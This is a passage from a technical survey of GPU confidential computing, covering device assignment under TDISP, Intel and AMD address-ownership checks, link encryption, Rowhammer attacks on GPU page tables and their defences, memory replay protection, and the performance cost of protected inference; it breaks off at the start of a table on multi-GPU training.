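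The hypervisor could also change the device's firmware after step 2, which would make the measurements outdated. AMD's firmware tells the CVM whether the device produced its measurements after the lock. On Intel systems, the CVM can send a random number for the device to sign together with new measurements. The lock request can forbid firmware updates; otherwise, a device may accept one even while running.

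### The four states

Intel (2023), in a guide for device makers, sets out what an interface may do in each of TDISP's four states:

| State | Configuration | Access to protected registers | DMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | The host can change it freely | The interface has no protected registers yet | Allowed without protection, for an ordinary virtual machine |
| Locked | A security-relevant change causes an error | Rejected | None |
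| Run | A security-relevant change causes an error | Allowed only from the trusted side, over the encrypted link | Allowed, marked as trusted |
| Error | The interface must be unlocked before reuse | Rejected | None |

Two routes stay open to the host in every state. One is any register range that the interface report marks as unprotected, so the CVM has to confirm that no sensitive range carries that mark. The other is the device's configuration space, which the host needs for routine management. A host can therefore still write to a BAR while the interface is running, and the device has to detect the write and stop. These host actions force an error once the interface is locked or running:

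- Moving a BAR, or changing another setting that affects the interface's security.
- Changing the requester ID, the number by which the IOMMU recognizes the device.
- Resetting the interface.
- Ending the SPDM session.
- Disabling link encryption, or tampering with packets so that their integrity check fails.

In the error state, the device must not reveal any of the CVM's data, and it must erase that data before returning to the unlocked state. The host can therefore use any of these actions to stop the job, but not to read its data.

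TDISP does not require the device to alert the CVM to an error, because the host could block or delay the alert. The device stops working. If the CVM then reads a register, it usually gets all ones, and it can query the interface's state to confirm the failure.

To release a device, a CVM requests that the hypervisor unbind the interface, then has to check with the TDX module that it is unbound. If the CVM relied on the hypervisor's reply, it might reuse a buffer for something else while the GPU could still read and write it.

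### How Intel and AMD check the mappings

A device can protect its own BARs, but it has no control over the CPU's page tables or the IOMMU. Intel protects both by having the TDX module manage their tables. The module keeps an ownership record for every page of device registers, much as Graviton's command processor does for device memory. The hypervisor can request a mapping, but when the CVM accepts it, the module checks that the page belongs to the right interface and sits at the expected address.

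For DMA, Intel added a second set of translation tables to the IOMMU, and only the TDX module can configure these tables. They lead to the same page table that translates the CVM's own memory accesses, so a private address always maps to the same memory for the CPU and the GPU. While a device is bound, the hypervisor can take back the CVM's private pages only if the CVM releases them. The module also requires the hypervisor to have old translations cleared from the IOMMU before it can reuse a page, which closes the same gap that Graviton closed inside the GPU.

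AMD lets the hypervisor keep writing its page tables and checks the result, an approach similar to CAGE's. A reverse map table (RMP) records the owner of each physical page. A second table, which the hypervisor cannot write, records which CVM each interface is assigned to. The IOMMU checks both tables when it translates an address and blocks the access if the page's owner and the interface's CVM do not match.

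The RMP also covers device registers. After the CVM compares the register ranges with the interface report, it requests validation from the Secure Processor, whose firmware checks the mapping before marking the ranges as validated. If the hypervisor later changes a page's record, the hardware clears the mark, and the CVM's next access to that page causes an exception.

Some GPUs complicate these checks by caching translations and sending physical addresses themselves, as *PAGE404* describes. Intel warns that the TDX module might not allow this for external devices unless the system has a suitable way to control their access. Intel's guide also requires devices to support addresses at least as wide as the host's, because a device that ignored the top bits of an address would treat two different locations as the same.

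### One remapping attempt

Suppose a GPU writes a model's answers to private page 5,000 of a CVM on an AMD server. That page maps to physical page 900,000, which belongs to the CVM. Whoever controls the hypervisor wants the answers to go to physical page 310,000, which the hypervisor can read.

| Step | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hypervisor changes its page table so that page 5,000 leads to 310,000 | The change succeeds, because the hypervisor controls this table |
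| 2 | It clears the old translation from the IOMMU's cache | The next access will use the new mapping |
| 3 | The GPU sends an answer over the encrypted link | The packet arrives intact and passes its integrity check |
| 4 | The IOMMU looks up the interface's owner and translates the address | The owner is the CVM, and the address leads to 310,000 |
| 5 | The IOMMU looks up page 310,000 in the RMP | The page belongs to the hypervisor, so the IOMMU blocks the write |
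| 6 | The root complex cuts the CVM off from its devices | The CVM's register writes have no effect, and its reads return all ones |

To restore the connection, the host has to unbind all the CVM's devices on that root complex, which destroys the CVM's data on them, and then rebind them. The CVM can repeat its checks before accepting the devices.

The hypervisor could try assigning page 310,000 to the CVM in the RMP before the write arrives. But the assignment clears the page's validated mark, which only the CVM can restore, so the access should still fail. The page would also become private to the CVM, so the hypervisor could no longer read it in plaintext.

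On an Intel server, the attempt fails at step 1 because the hypervisor cannot edit the table that private DMA uses.

The hypervisor might target the registers instead:

| The host's attempt | Intel TDX Connect | AMD SEV-TIO |
|---|---|---|
| Map another device's registers before the CVM accepts them | The ownership check fails | The interface report reveals the mismatch, and the firmware checks the mapping before validating it |
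| Change the mapping after the CVM has accepted it | The new mapping is pending until the CVM accepts it | The validated mark disappears, and the next access causes an exception |
| Move the device's BAR after the lock | The interface enters the error state | The interface enters the error state |

### What link encryption does

Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), the PCIe standard for link encryption, protects packets between the CPU's root port and the device. TDX Connect uses selective IDE, in which only those two ends hold the keys, so a switch between them or an attacker probing the bus cannot read the data or alter it undetected. IDE also prevents another device from impersonating the GPU.

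IDE does not check whether an address leads to the right place. In the remapping attempt above, the answer crossed the link securely, and only the ownership check prevented the leak. The two protections are connected by the T bit in each packet, which marks traffic from a trusted environment. IDE prevents anyone from changing this bit in transit, and Intel's IOMMU uses it to choose between the trusted tables and the hypervisor's.

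All the interfaces on a device normally share one encrypted stream to the CPU, so the encryption does not separate two CVMs that use virtual functions of the same GPU. On the CPU side, the IOMMU distinguishes them by requester ID. Inside the GPU, the device itself has to keep their data apart, which raises the same page-table and shared-memory problems that Graviton addressed.

IDE can also leave packet header information visible. An optional feature encrypts part of each header to reduce leakage through side channels, but both the CPU and the device have to support it. Without this encryption, an attacker on the bus could observe which addresses the GPU accesses.

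### Direct access or a bounce buffer

| | Bounce buffer | TDISP with IDE |
|---|---|---|
| Route for data | Ciphertext in memory shared with the host | Directly to and from the CVM's private memory |
| Protection against redirection | The tag and counter on each message | Address checks on the CPU and a locked device configuration |
| What stays visible | Message lengths, timing and some queue data | Traffic sizes and timing on the bus, and possibly addresses |
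| CPU support | CVMs | CVMs, plus TDISP and IDE support in the root complex, IOMMU and firmware |
| GPU support | Its own protected memory and encryption | Its own protected memory, TDISP and IDE |
| Switch support | None needed | It must pass IDE traffic through |

Both methods still need the protections inside the GPU described in earlier sections. Under TDISP, the device maker decides how the GPU isolates its memory.

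Direct access could remove some of the queue weaknesses that Gu and colleagues found on the H100, and the CPU would no longer have to encrypt each transfer in software.

In exchange, the CVM has to trust the GPU more. With direct access, a faulty or compromised GPU can reach any private memory that the CVM's settings allow, whereas a bounce buffer limits it to the memory that the CVM shares with everyone. According to Intel's guide, a CVM that accepts even one interface has to trust the security manager for the whole device. The July 2025 version of AMD's firmware interface does not yet let the CVM apply its own page tables to a device, so the CVM cannot use them to limit the GPU's access.

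### Announced, shipped and usable

Direct access works only if the CPU, the GPU, the host's software and the CVM's software all support it. CPU support came first. In the Intel post *Announcing Intel® TDX Connect Support on Intel® Xeon® 6*, AnandP wrote that many Xeon 6 processors had the necessary hardware, but expected operating systems and devices to be ready only later in 2025. Microsoft had committed to supporting direct access in future Azure machines, but the work was still in early development. Intel's specification for communication between the CVM and the hypervisor was still labelled a draft in February 2026 (Intel, 2026).

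AMD's firmware specification was a technical preview in July 2025, and AMD warned that later versions might not be compatible with it.

Linux support has arrived in stages. According to the Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'*, version 6.19 added link encryption for AMD systems but only skeleton code for binding a device to a CVM. Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM*, lists four phases: link encryption, locking and accepting a device, protected register access and DMA, and attestation. Patches for the second phase appeared in February 2026, but direct access to private memory depends on the third.

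Intel's Linux code was at an earlier stage. Xu (2026), in *[PATCH v2 00/31] PCI/TSM*, proposed link encryption for TDX Connect in March and called the goal of including it in Linux 7.1 "quite aggressive". Gao's patch (2026) entered a development branch in May. It creates a virtual device that lets Linux communicate with the TDX module, which is groundwork for TDX Connect but does not itself give a GPU access to private memory.

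A cloud provider could offer direct access before the standard Linux kernel supports it by using its own modified kernel. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes already list a modified Linux 6.12 for Intel hosts (NVIDIA, 2025). But the same notes describe only bounce-buffer modes for Hopper, the Blackwell B200 and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper, from the same month, presents TDISP as a second way to connect a GPU to a CVM, and AnandP wrote that NVIDIA planned to support it on Blackwell. A year later, the Blackwell benchmark study found that NVIDIA's driver still used bounce buffers.

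| Component | Status of direct access | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon 6 | Hardware shipped on many models; software interface still a draft | February 2026 |
| AMD CPUs with SEV-TIO | Firmware interface published as a technical preview | July 2025 |
| Linux | Link encryption merged for AMD; Intel support and direct access still in development | May 2026 |
| NVIDIA Hopper | Shipped with bounce buffers | August 2025 |
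| NVIDIA Blackwell | Direct access planned; shipped software uses bounce buffers | August 2026 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | Confidential computing announced, which does not by itself imply direct access | 2026 |
| AMD Instinct accelerators | Unconfirmed; SEV-TIO is a feature of AMD's CPUs | – |

None of this evidence shows that customers could use a GPU with the full path, although a provider may have added one since. Anyone renting an accelerator in late 2026 should therefore assume that their data passes through a bounce buffer. If a provider advertises direct access, the customer can check from inside the CVM that the interface is running, that the device's report matches its register mappings, and that the CVM itself approved the device's access to private memory.

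## Protecting page tables and data from memory corruption

The protections described so far control who may write a page table, but they all assume that the table still contains what was written. If a bit in an entry changes by itself, no command reaches Graviton's command processor, no write arrives over the BARs, and the driver in the CVM receives no request. The memory management unit then uses the altered entry. For example, flipping only bit 19 of physical page number 120,000 changes it to 644,288, a page 2 GB further on that may belong to someone else.

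Designs that check the physical page after translation, as CAGE does, resist page table corruption better. But CAGE's granule table is itself stored in memory, so it needs protection from corruption too.

### Bit flips from software

DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. Opening one row many times in quick succession drains charge from nearby rows, and some of their bits flip. A program can cause this effect, called Rowhammer, just by reading memory it is allowed to read.

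Researchers have known about Rowhammer in CPU memory for over a decade. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer bit flips on a discrete graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. The attack produced only eight flips across four memory banks, but similar flips in a neural network's weights reduced its accuracy by up to 80%.

Three attacks published in 2026 targeted the GPU's address translation instead:

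| Attack | What the flip corrupted | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer | A page table entry | Access to all GPU and CPU memory | Error correction and IOMMU off |
| GeForge | A page directory entry, which leads to a page table | The same | IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | A page table entry | Access to all GPU memory, then administrator rights on the host | Error correction off; worked with the IOMMU on |

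In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 17 A6000s and found bit flips on 16, which showed that the first result had not come from one bad card. In four banks, their method found 379 flips, compared with 11 for the GPUHammer code. Once they had located a suitable flip, the attack took 63 seconds on average. In *GeForge*, Wan also attacked a consumer card, the RTX 3060. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that GeForge caused 1,171 flips on that card and 202 on the A6000.

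GPUBreach shows what a corrupted page table exposes. Lin and colleagues ran an attacker's program and a victim's program in turn on one A6000. The attacker read secret keys from an NVIDIA cryptography library and copied a language model's weights. In another test, it changed one instruction in NVIDIA's matrix library, and the accuracy of five image classifiers fell from 57–80% to about 0.1%. The classifiers' running times changed by less than 7%, so a user would have had trouble noticing the cause.

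### A confidential GPU with one tenant

The attacker in GPUBreach was an unprivileged GPU user, not the host. On an H100 in confidential mode, the host cannot start GPU programs, so it could not carry out the attack as published.

The danger would come from code inside the CVM, such as customers' code that a service might run on the GPU or a malicious package that a developer might install. If such code corrupted a page table entry, it could reach other users' prompts and the weights, which are all inside the CPR. The filters on the bus would not help, because the accesses would come from the GPU's own compute engines.

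Nobody has shown that GPUBreach works under confidential computing. Lin and colleagues list its applicability there as "Unknown", but they note that unified memory, which the attack requires, is available in that mode. The H100 uses a different type of memory from the A6000.

If the host can still reach the unprotected part of device memory through a BAR, it might be able to disturb protected rows just across the boundary. The Rowhammer papers study unprivileged GPU users, so they do not cover this case. Leaving a band of unused rows at the boundary would be a precaution that takes up little memory.

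### Error correction and GPUThor

The usual defence is an error-correcting code (ECC), a few extra bits stored with the data. On the A6000, every 16 bytes of data have a 1-byte code that corrects one flipped bit and detects two. Three flipped bits can look like a single flip somewhere else, in which case the hardware changes the wrong bit.

The ECC codes take up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 GB on a 48 GB card. Lin and colleagues report a slowdown of up to 10% on GDDR cards. Hu and colleagues report a slowdown of 3% to 10% and up to 12% less memory bandwidth. Owners can switch ECC off to avoid these losses, and Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies renting out A6000 and A4000 cards with it off by default.

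ECC stopped the earlier attacks because flips were so rare that two almost never fell in the same 16 bytes. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) caused many more flips, between 72,000 and 377,000 per gigabyte with ECC off, on four workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. Four banks of the A5000, the worst-affected card, had 306 pairs of flips within 16 bytes, or about one pair for every 300 flips, and two triples.

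They could test ECC itself only on the A6000, because the company that rented them the other cards did not let them turn it on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack gained control of the host with ECC enabled on all four cards, but the paper shows this for the A6000 alone. The results came from four banks, about 1% of that card's memory:

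| Error with ECC on | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Detected but not correctable | 94, about one an hour | The GPU stopped all programs and needed a reset |
| Not detected | 1 | The GPU continued with wrong data |

The undetected error could redirect a page table entry. The researchers used it to gain administrator rights on the host even with the IOMMU on.

Attackers can exploit detected errors even though the GPU shuts down after each one. Lin and colleagues found that programs keep running for about 10 milliseconds after the error, and during that time the GPU still translates addresses with the corrupted entry. They could use 26 of the 94 errors this way, though they reached the host's memory only with the IOMMU off. Finding usable errors without crashing the card took four days, and the attack took under two minutes.

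The delay looks like the easier weakness to fix. A memory management unit that refused any entry with a detected error would limit an attacker to undetected errors, and the experiment found just one. This fix would not prevent the crashes. If each reset takes 18 minutes, which is typical for a cloud server, an attacker could keep the GPU out of service more than a fifth of the time.

### Separating the tables, or checking them

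Rowhammer works only over short distances, so a driver can protect page tables by keeping them away from memory that programs control. NVIDIA's driver does this at first, placing the tables in 2 MB blocks. Hu and colleagues found a gap of roughly 270 MB between the first tables and the first user data. Once the initial space is full, however, the driver puts new tables among users' pages, and both GDDRHammer and GPUBreach depended on this.

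A fixed region for page tables would remove the overlap. The gap around it has to allow for the chips' layout, because physically adjacent rows can have addresses far apart. Hu and colleagues saw bit flips up to 15 rows away by address. At an average of 768 KB per row across the whole card, a 15-row gap would take about 11 MB on each side, which is negligible on a 48 GB card.

Separation does not protect weights, so the accuracy loss in GPUHammer would still be possible. The GPU also reads page tables whenever it translates an address, so a program might disturb one table by making the GPU read another. Lin and colleagues consider this possible in theory but harder on GPUs than on CPUs, because GPU memory takes longer to respond.

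Protection also depends on who chooses where page tables go in memory. In NVIDIA's confidential mode, the driver in the CVM can keep page tables and data apart. Graviton leaves the choice to an untrusted driver, and its command processor checks only that a page is free, protected and correctly owned. A hostile driver could therefore place a victim's page table beside an attacker's data without failing a check. On memory vulnerable to Rowhammer, Graviton's hardware would have to reserve a region for page tables.

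The strongest protection for page tables is an authentication tag on their entries, computed with a key that never leaves the chip. Before using an entry, the hardware recalculates the tag and compares it with the stored one. However many bits have flipped, the chance that the tags still match is negligible. Lin and colleagues write that such checks would fully stop GPUBreach. Research designs for these checks exist for CPUs, but a GPU would need new hardware to support them.

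The tags would take little space. Mapping 80 GB with 4 KB pages takes 160 MB of entries, so an 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes of entries would add 20 MB. With 2 MB pages, the entries take only 640 KB.

| Defence | What it prevents | What can still happen | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECC | Damage from single flips, in tables and data | Undetected errors of three or more flips; brief use of detected ones | 6.25% of memory and up to 10% of speed on GDDR6 cards |
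| Tables kept apart | Flips in tables caused by reading nearby data | Flips in weights; possibly flips caused by reading other tables | A driver change and a small gap |
| Tags on table entries | Use of an altered entry | Flips in weights | New hardware and about 0.03% of memory |
| Counting how often each row opens | The flips themselves | Attacks that evade the counting | New memory chips and controllers |

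The last row of the table refers to newer memory standards, in which the chip requests time to refresh the neighbours of a heavily used memory row. Hu and colleagues caution that a standard alone is not enough, because DDR5 includes such a refresh command but studies found that CPUs do not issue it.

### NVIDIA's advice

In July 2025, after GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers to enable ECC, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. It published a new notice on 21 August 2026 because of GPUThor. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, summarizes the new advice. ECC remains the first step, but NVIDIA now combines it with these measures:

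- Turn on the IOMMU and confirm that it limits what the GPU can access.
- Use data-centre GPUs where security matters most.
- Watch for memory errors, unexpected resets and rows that the GPU has taken out of use.
- Review which users and programs share a GPU.

The IOMMU does not stop one GPU program from accessing another's data, so a customer worried about stolen weights gains little from it. Monitoring can also miss an attack. In the GPUThor experiments, the count of corrected errors largely stopped rising after a few thousand, and the GPU does not retire a row after an undetected error.

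AMD responded to the first attack much as NVIDIA did, with a *GPUHammer* bulletin that points to the ECC feature it supports for GDDR6. The bulletin does not show whether bit flips occur on AMD's cards.

### The evidence for HBM

Data-centre GPUs such as the H100 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks inside the package. The published tests include few of these GPUs:

| GPU | Memory | Attack tested | Flips |
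|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | All five | Yes |
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 | GDDR6 | GPUThor | Yes |
| RTX 3060 | GDDR6 | GeForge | Yes |
| RTX 3080, laptop version | GDDR6 | GPUHammer, GPUThor | No |
| A10 | GDDR6 | GPUThor | No |
| Workstation and server cards of the Ada generation | GDDR6 | GDDRHammer, GPUThor | No |
| RTX 4090 | GDDR6X | GPUThor | No |
| A30 | HBM2 | GPUThor | No |
| A100 | HBM2e | GPUHammer | No |

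The A100 result comes from *GPUHammer* (2025), whose method was far weaker than GPUThor's. The A30 withstood GPUThor's method, but the researchers had developed it for the A6000's memory and its defence. They suggest that attacking other cards may require more sophisticated attack patterns, or that those cards may not be vulnerable.

Hu and colleagues cite earlier work that found Rowhammer in HBM2 chips, so HBM is not inherently immune. HBM3 chips also correct errors internally, with 32 check bits for every 272 bits of data, but researchers have already defeated internal correction in DDR5 memory. Lin and colleagues interpret NVIDIA's 2025 notice as saying that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may also be affected. On this evidence, an HBM GPU with ECC is clearly the safer choice, but the tests did not include an H100 or any Blackwell GPU.

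### What the package does and doesn't protect

Graviton and NVIDIA's confidential mode leave device memory unencrypted on the grounds that an attacker cannot get inside the package. This reasoning assumes that nobody can read the memory with a probe and that nobody can alter it. Rowhammer does not affect the first assumption, but it may undermine the second, because the attack requires only a program running on the chip. The LÆGIS paging scheme also relies on the second assumption.

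When memory chips sit outside the package, both claims fail, and protecting the memory takes several layers.

The memory controller hides the contents of memory by encrypting each block, typically 64 bytes, as it leaves the chip and decrypting it on return. The encryption depends on the block's address, so the same weights produce different ciphertext at different addresses. Encryption does not show whether a block is genuine, so if someone alters the ciphertext, the controller still decrypts it and passes on the result.

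An authentication tag reveals changes to a block of memory. The tag also covers the block's address, so an attacker cannot move a valid block elsewhere without detection. But they can still restore an old block and its old tag to the same address, and the block will pass the check.

### A replayed page table

Suppose context B has a scratch buffer in physical page 120,000. B frees the page, and context A then uses it for weights. The attacker can read and replace data in the memory chips but has no keys.

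| Step | B's page table | Version of the table's block |
|---|---|---|
| 1. B uses its buffer, and the attacker copies the encrypted block and its tag | Leads to page 120,000 | 7 |
| 2. B frees the page, and the driver removes the mapping | No mapping | 8 |
| 3. A stores weights in page 120,000 | No mapping | 8 |
| 4. The attacker puts the old block and tag back | Leads to page 120,000 again | 7 in memory, 8 expected |

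With encryption alone, the old block decrypts to a valid entry, and B can read A's weights. This is a remapping attack, even though the attacker never learned what the table contained. A tag without a version number does not help, because the GPU produced the old block's tag for that same address. The GPU can reject the block only if it tracks the current version number, which is 8 here, and includes the version number in the tag.

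The version numbers also need protection, since an attacker who could restore an old block along with its old number would go undetected. They are too large to keep on the chip, because an 80 GB memory has about 1.3 billion 64-byte blocks, and an 8-byte version number for each would take 10 GB.

An integrity tree lets the chip keep version numbers in external memory and still detect when an attacker restores an old one. The numbers are stored in groups of, say, eight. Each group has a tag that depends on a number one level up, those numbers form groups of their own, and so on until a single group remains, which the chip stores internally. Restoring an old number at any level creates a mismatch with the level above. To hide it, the attacker would have to change every level up to the group on the chip, which they can't reach.

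The tree adds memory traffic. With groups of eight, a tree for 80 GB has 11 levels, so one read could require up to ten more if no groups are cached. Caches avoid most of these extra reads in practice, but an accelerator streaming gigabytes of weights has little time for the rest.

Tags without version numbers are enough to protect against Rowhammer, because random bit flips cannot recreate an old block together with its matching tag. Integrity trees are meant for attackers who can write to the memory chips directly.

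### Leaving out the tree

Neural networks access memory in such regular patterns that an accelerator can detect memory corruption without an integrity tree. *TNPU* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to do this in a neural processing unit.

An ordinary processor needs a version number for each block because a program may write to any block at any time. An NPU moves data between external and on-chip memory in large pieces called tiles, on explicit instructions. A model's weights are written once, when the model loads. A layer's output is written once and read by later layers before it is overwritten. All the blocks of a tensor, an array of the model's data, therefore normally have the same version number.

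TNPU keeps one version number per tensor. While the NPU is partway through writing a tensor, the finished and unfinished tiles need separate numbers, which merge into one when the tensor is complete. Trusted software in a TEE on the CPU stores the version numbers and supplies the right one with each transfer. The integrity tags remain in external memory, where an attacker can reach them, but an old tag fails verification because it belongs to an old version.

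The language model Llama 3 8B has 16 GB of weights, which fill 250 million blocks but belong to only about 290 tensors. At 8 bytes each, version numbers take less than 3 KB if stored per tensor, compared with 2 GB if stored per block.

The key-value cache would probably fit the scheme too, although it grows during a conversation. Each new token adds data without changing existing data, so one version number could cover the whole conversation, as long as the number changes before anyone reuses the memory.

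The method is harder to use on GPUs because any thread can write to any address that its program has mapped. If a program changed one value in the middle of a tensor, the tensor would contain blocks of two different versions. The method also requires trusting the software that keeps the list of version numbers. If the host's driver supplied those numbers, it could give an old number and get the matching old block accepted.

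### Which GPUs encrypt their memory

The H100 does not encrypt its memory, and the A6000 appears to store plaintext as well, in chips that an attacker could probe on the board. The evidence comes from Rowhammer bit flips. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, 347 of the 379 flips turned a 0 into a 1, and the number of flips depended heavily on the data pattern the program had written. Encrypted memory would hold random-looking bits whatever the program wrote, so flips would go in both directions about equally often.

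NVIDIA lists the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell for confidential computing, but the card's GDDR7 memory chips are on the circuit board, so the argument that relies on memory being inside the GPU package does not apply. Support for confidential computing does not by itself mean that a card encrypts this memory or would detect a replayed block. A customer whose threat model includes physical tampering in the server room should get answers from NVIDIA on both points before loading weights onto this card, or choose a GPU with its memory in the package.

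## What protection costs in inference and training

An H100 or B200 in confidential mode leaves its own memory unencrypted and filters the host's accesses only where they enter the chip. A GPU program that multiplies weights already in device memory doesn't go through that filter, so it runs at almost full speed. Yang and colleagues found that ordinary programs on an H100 ran 0.48% longer on average with protection on. Yin and Wang (2026) measured matrix multiplication on a B300, a newer Blackwell GPU, at 99.8% of its normal speed.

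Published slowdowns for whole jobs range from nothing measurable to a factor of almost 82, because a job has to move data and commands in and out of the GPU as well as compute on it.

### Where the time goes

The CPU encrypts each transfer in software, and NVIDIA's driver uses only about one CPU core per GPU for this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports about 10 GB/s for large copies to a B200, compared with about 50 GB/s without protection. Adding threads did not increase the speed, and using 16 reduced it to 5.4 GB/s. Setting up the cipher also adds 3 to 6 microseconds to each small copy, regardless of size.

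Launching a GPU program took 15.7 microseconds on a protected B200 instead of 3.45. The extra 12 microseconds don't depend on how long the program runs, so they matter most for language models, which can run hundreds of short programs to produce one token.

Yang and colleagues also found that, with protection on the H100, allocating device memory took 5.67 times as long and freeing it took 10.54 times as long, which they attribute to the way Intel's TDX isolates a CVM's memory. This barely affects a server that allocates its memory once at start-up. Programs that rely on unified memory slow down far more, because every page that moves must be encrypted. With protection, they took 189 times as long on average as unprotected programs that used explicit copies, compared with 5.3 times as long without protection.

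When a model spans several GPUs, protection slows each exchange between them. A small write from one B200 to another took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. Large transfers lost about 11% of their bandwidth when copy engines moved the data and 18% when compute engines did. The Blackwell study reports a 10% loss for all-reduce, an operation that adds up results from all the GPUs, but its figures (156 GB/s against 185) give a loss of 16%.

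Confidential mode also slows serving indirectly. Serving software normally fetches each new token in the background while it prepares the next step. In confidential mode, the copy call blocks until the CPU has decrypted the token. Although the token is tiny, the scheduler has to wait for it, and the GPU sits idle.

### A formula for the added time

For a job on one GPU, this gives a rough estimate:

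added time = B × (1/E − 1/R) + L × c

B is the number of bytes that move between the CPU and GPU, E is the copying speed with encryption, R is the ordinary copying speed, L is the number of launches and c is the extra time per launch. The two examples below use these inputs:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| E | 10 GB/s | Measured on a B200 |
| R | 50 GB/s | Measured on a B200, rounded |
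| c | 12 microseconds | Measured on a B200 |
| Requests served together | 64 | Assumption |
| Tokens in each prompt and each answer | 1,000 | Assumption |
| Size of a token in transit | 8 bytes | Assumption |
| Unprotected time per generation step | 20 ms | Assumption |
| Launches per step | 185 or 5 | 185 is the Blackwell study's figure for one vLLM server; 5 is an assumption |

In the large-batch job, the prompts and answers total about 1 MB, which adds less than a tenth of a millisecond. The 185,000 launches, 185 for each of 1,000 steps, add 2.2 seconds to a 20-second job, or 11%.

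Software can avoid most of this with CUDA graphs, which record a sequence of launches once and replay it with a single command. If graphs cut the number of launches to five per step, the launches add 0.06 seconds, or 0.3%.

If the server runs short of device memory, it may have to move every user's key-value cache to CPU memory and back. This example assumes that happens once, with longer conversations of 8,000 tokens each. At Llama 3 8B's 128 KB per token, one conversation takes 1.05 GB, so moving 64 of them out and back transfers 134 GB. Without protection, the job takes 20 seconds of computing and 2.7 seconds of copying. Encryption adds 10.7 seconds, which makes the job 48% longer even with only five launches per step. At the 3 GB/s that Yang and colleagues measured on their H100 server, the job would take almost three times as long as it does without protection.

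The formula assumes that copying and computing do not overlap, and it leaves out the blocked scheduler and all traffic between GPUs. It can also underestimate the delay. In a synthetic test with 181 launches per step, it predicts 2.2 ms, but the Blackwell study measured 3.7 ms. And with all eight GPUs in one CVM, each launch took about 31 microseconds.

### Serving on Blackwell

The Blackwell study used one server with Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200s. Each comparison kept the disks, model and GPUs the same and switched only the protection, on both the CPU and the GPU. The models ran on SGLang, an open-source serving framework:

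| Model | B200s | Configuration | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | SGLang as shipped, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, compressed | 1 | Patched SGLang, 1 to 32 requests | None measurable |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1 | SGLang as shipped, background fetching off in both modes | 1.7–2.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4 | Patched, 32 requests, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% |
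| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | The same | 2.8–3.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | Patched, 32 requests, 256-token answers | 14.4% |

The first two rows show how much the overhead depends on the software. The patch moves the token copy to a separate thread, so the scheduler no longer waits for it. Nemotron lost little without the patch because its design prevents background fetching, so it had no overlap to lose.

The MiniMax runs used tensor parallelism, which splits each layer among the GPUs and makes them combine their results after every layer. While the model processes a prompt, these exchanges cover all the prompt's tokens at once and delay the computation. During generation, they cover one token per user and add little delay. A long answer therefore spreads the delay from its prompt over more tokens. Using four GPUs instead of eight roughly halved the loss and kept 94% of the throughput, so a customer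 may be better off splitting a model across no more GPUs than it needs.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports performance losses of 1.0% to 7.5% for Qwen3.5-397B on B300s, again with patched SGLang. The post advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of its fourteen settings lost 2% or less. It lists time to first token among the metrics collected but gives no results for it.

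The overhead looks much higher with unpatched software. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) ran Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s with vLLM, another popular framework. Confidential computing increased the time between tokens by 118% for a single short request and by 49% for 32 long ones. On one GPU, speculative decoding raised the overhead from 21–26% to about 70% because it needs extra trips between the CPU and GPU. Yin and Wang report throughput losses of 13–27% on Blackwell and say that restoring a key-value cache from CPU memory can take more than twice as long.

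These results are compatible because the 1% overhead applies to a patched server with plenty of work per launch, while the overhead above 100% applies to an unpatched server answering a single user. Comparing providers' overhead figures therefore requires knowing the framework version and the load.

### The H100 and the speed of encryption

Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on one H100 NVL with vLLM. Protection reduced throughput by about 12% for single requests with 128-token sequences, but did not reduce it for batches of 128 with 1,024-token sequences. When training image classifiers, protection reduced throughput by 24% on average with batches of 64 images and by 7.3% with batches of 1,024. The slowdown in Graviton's emulation and ITX also shrank as computation grew relative to fixed overhead.

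The studies disagree most about copying. Tan, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *PipeLLM*, measured nearly twice the speed that Yang and colleagues did, on the same generation of GPU:

| Study | GPU | Protected copies to the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | H100 NVL | 3.03 GB/s |
| Tan and colleagues | H100 SXM | 5.83 GB/s |
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | B200 | About 10 GB/s; 3.5 in a separate test |
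| Verma and Drean | B300 | 4–11 GB/s from pinned memory, 15.0 from ordinary memory |

Much of the difference probably comes from the CPU. Yang and colleagues fixed their CPU at 2.1 GHz, where one core could encrypt only 3.36 GB/s, while Tan and colleagues list theirs at 4.1 GHz. The encryption library also affects speed. NVIDIA's operations guide (2025) recommends OpenSSL 3.5 or newer, which uses wider processor instructions.

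The last row contradicts the standard advice to pin buffers, which means locking them in host memory so that the GPU can fetch them directly. A protected GPU cannot read the CVM's private memory, so pinning loses its purpose, and on the B300 it made copies slower. Yang and colleagues found pinned and unpinned memory about equally fast on the H100.

### Training on several GPUs

| Study | Hardware | Job | Reported cost |
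|---|---|---|---|
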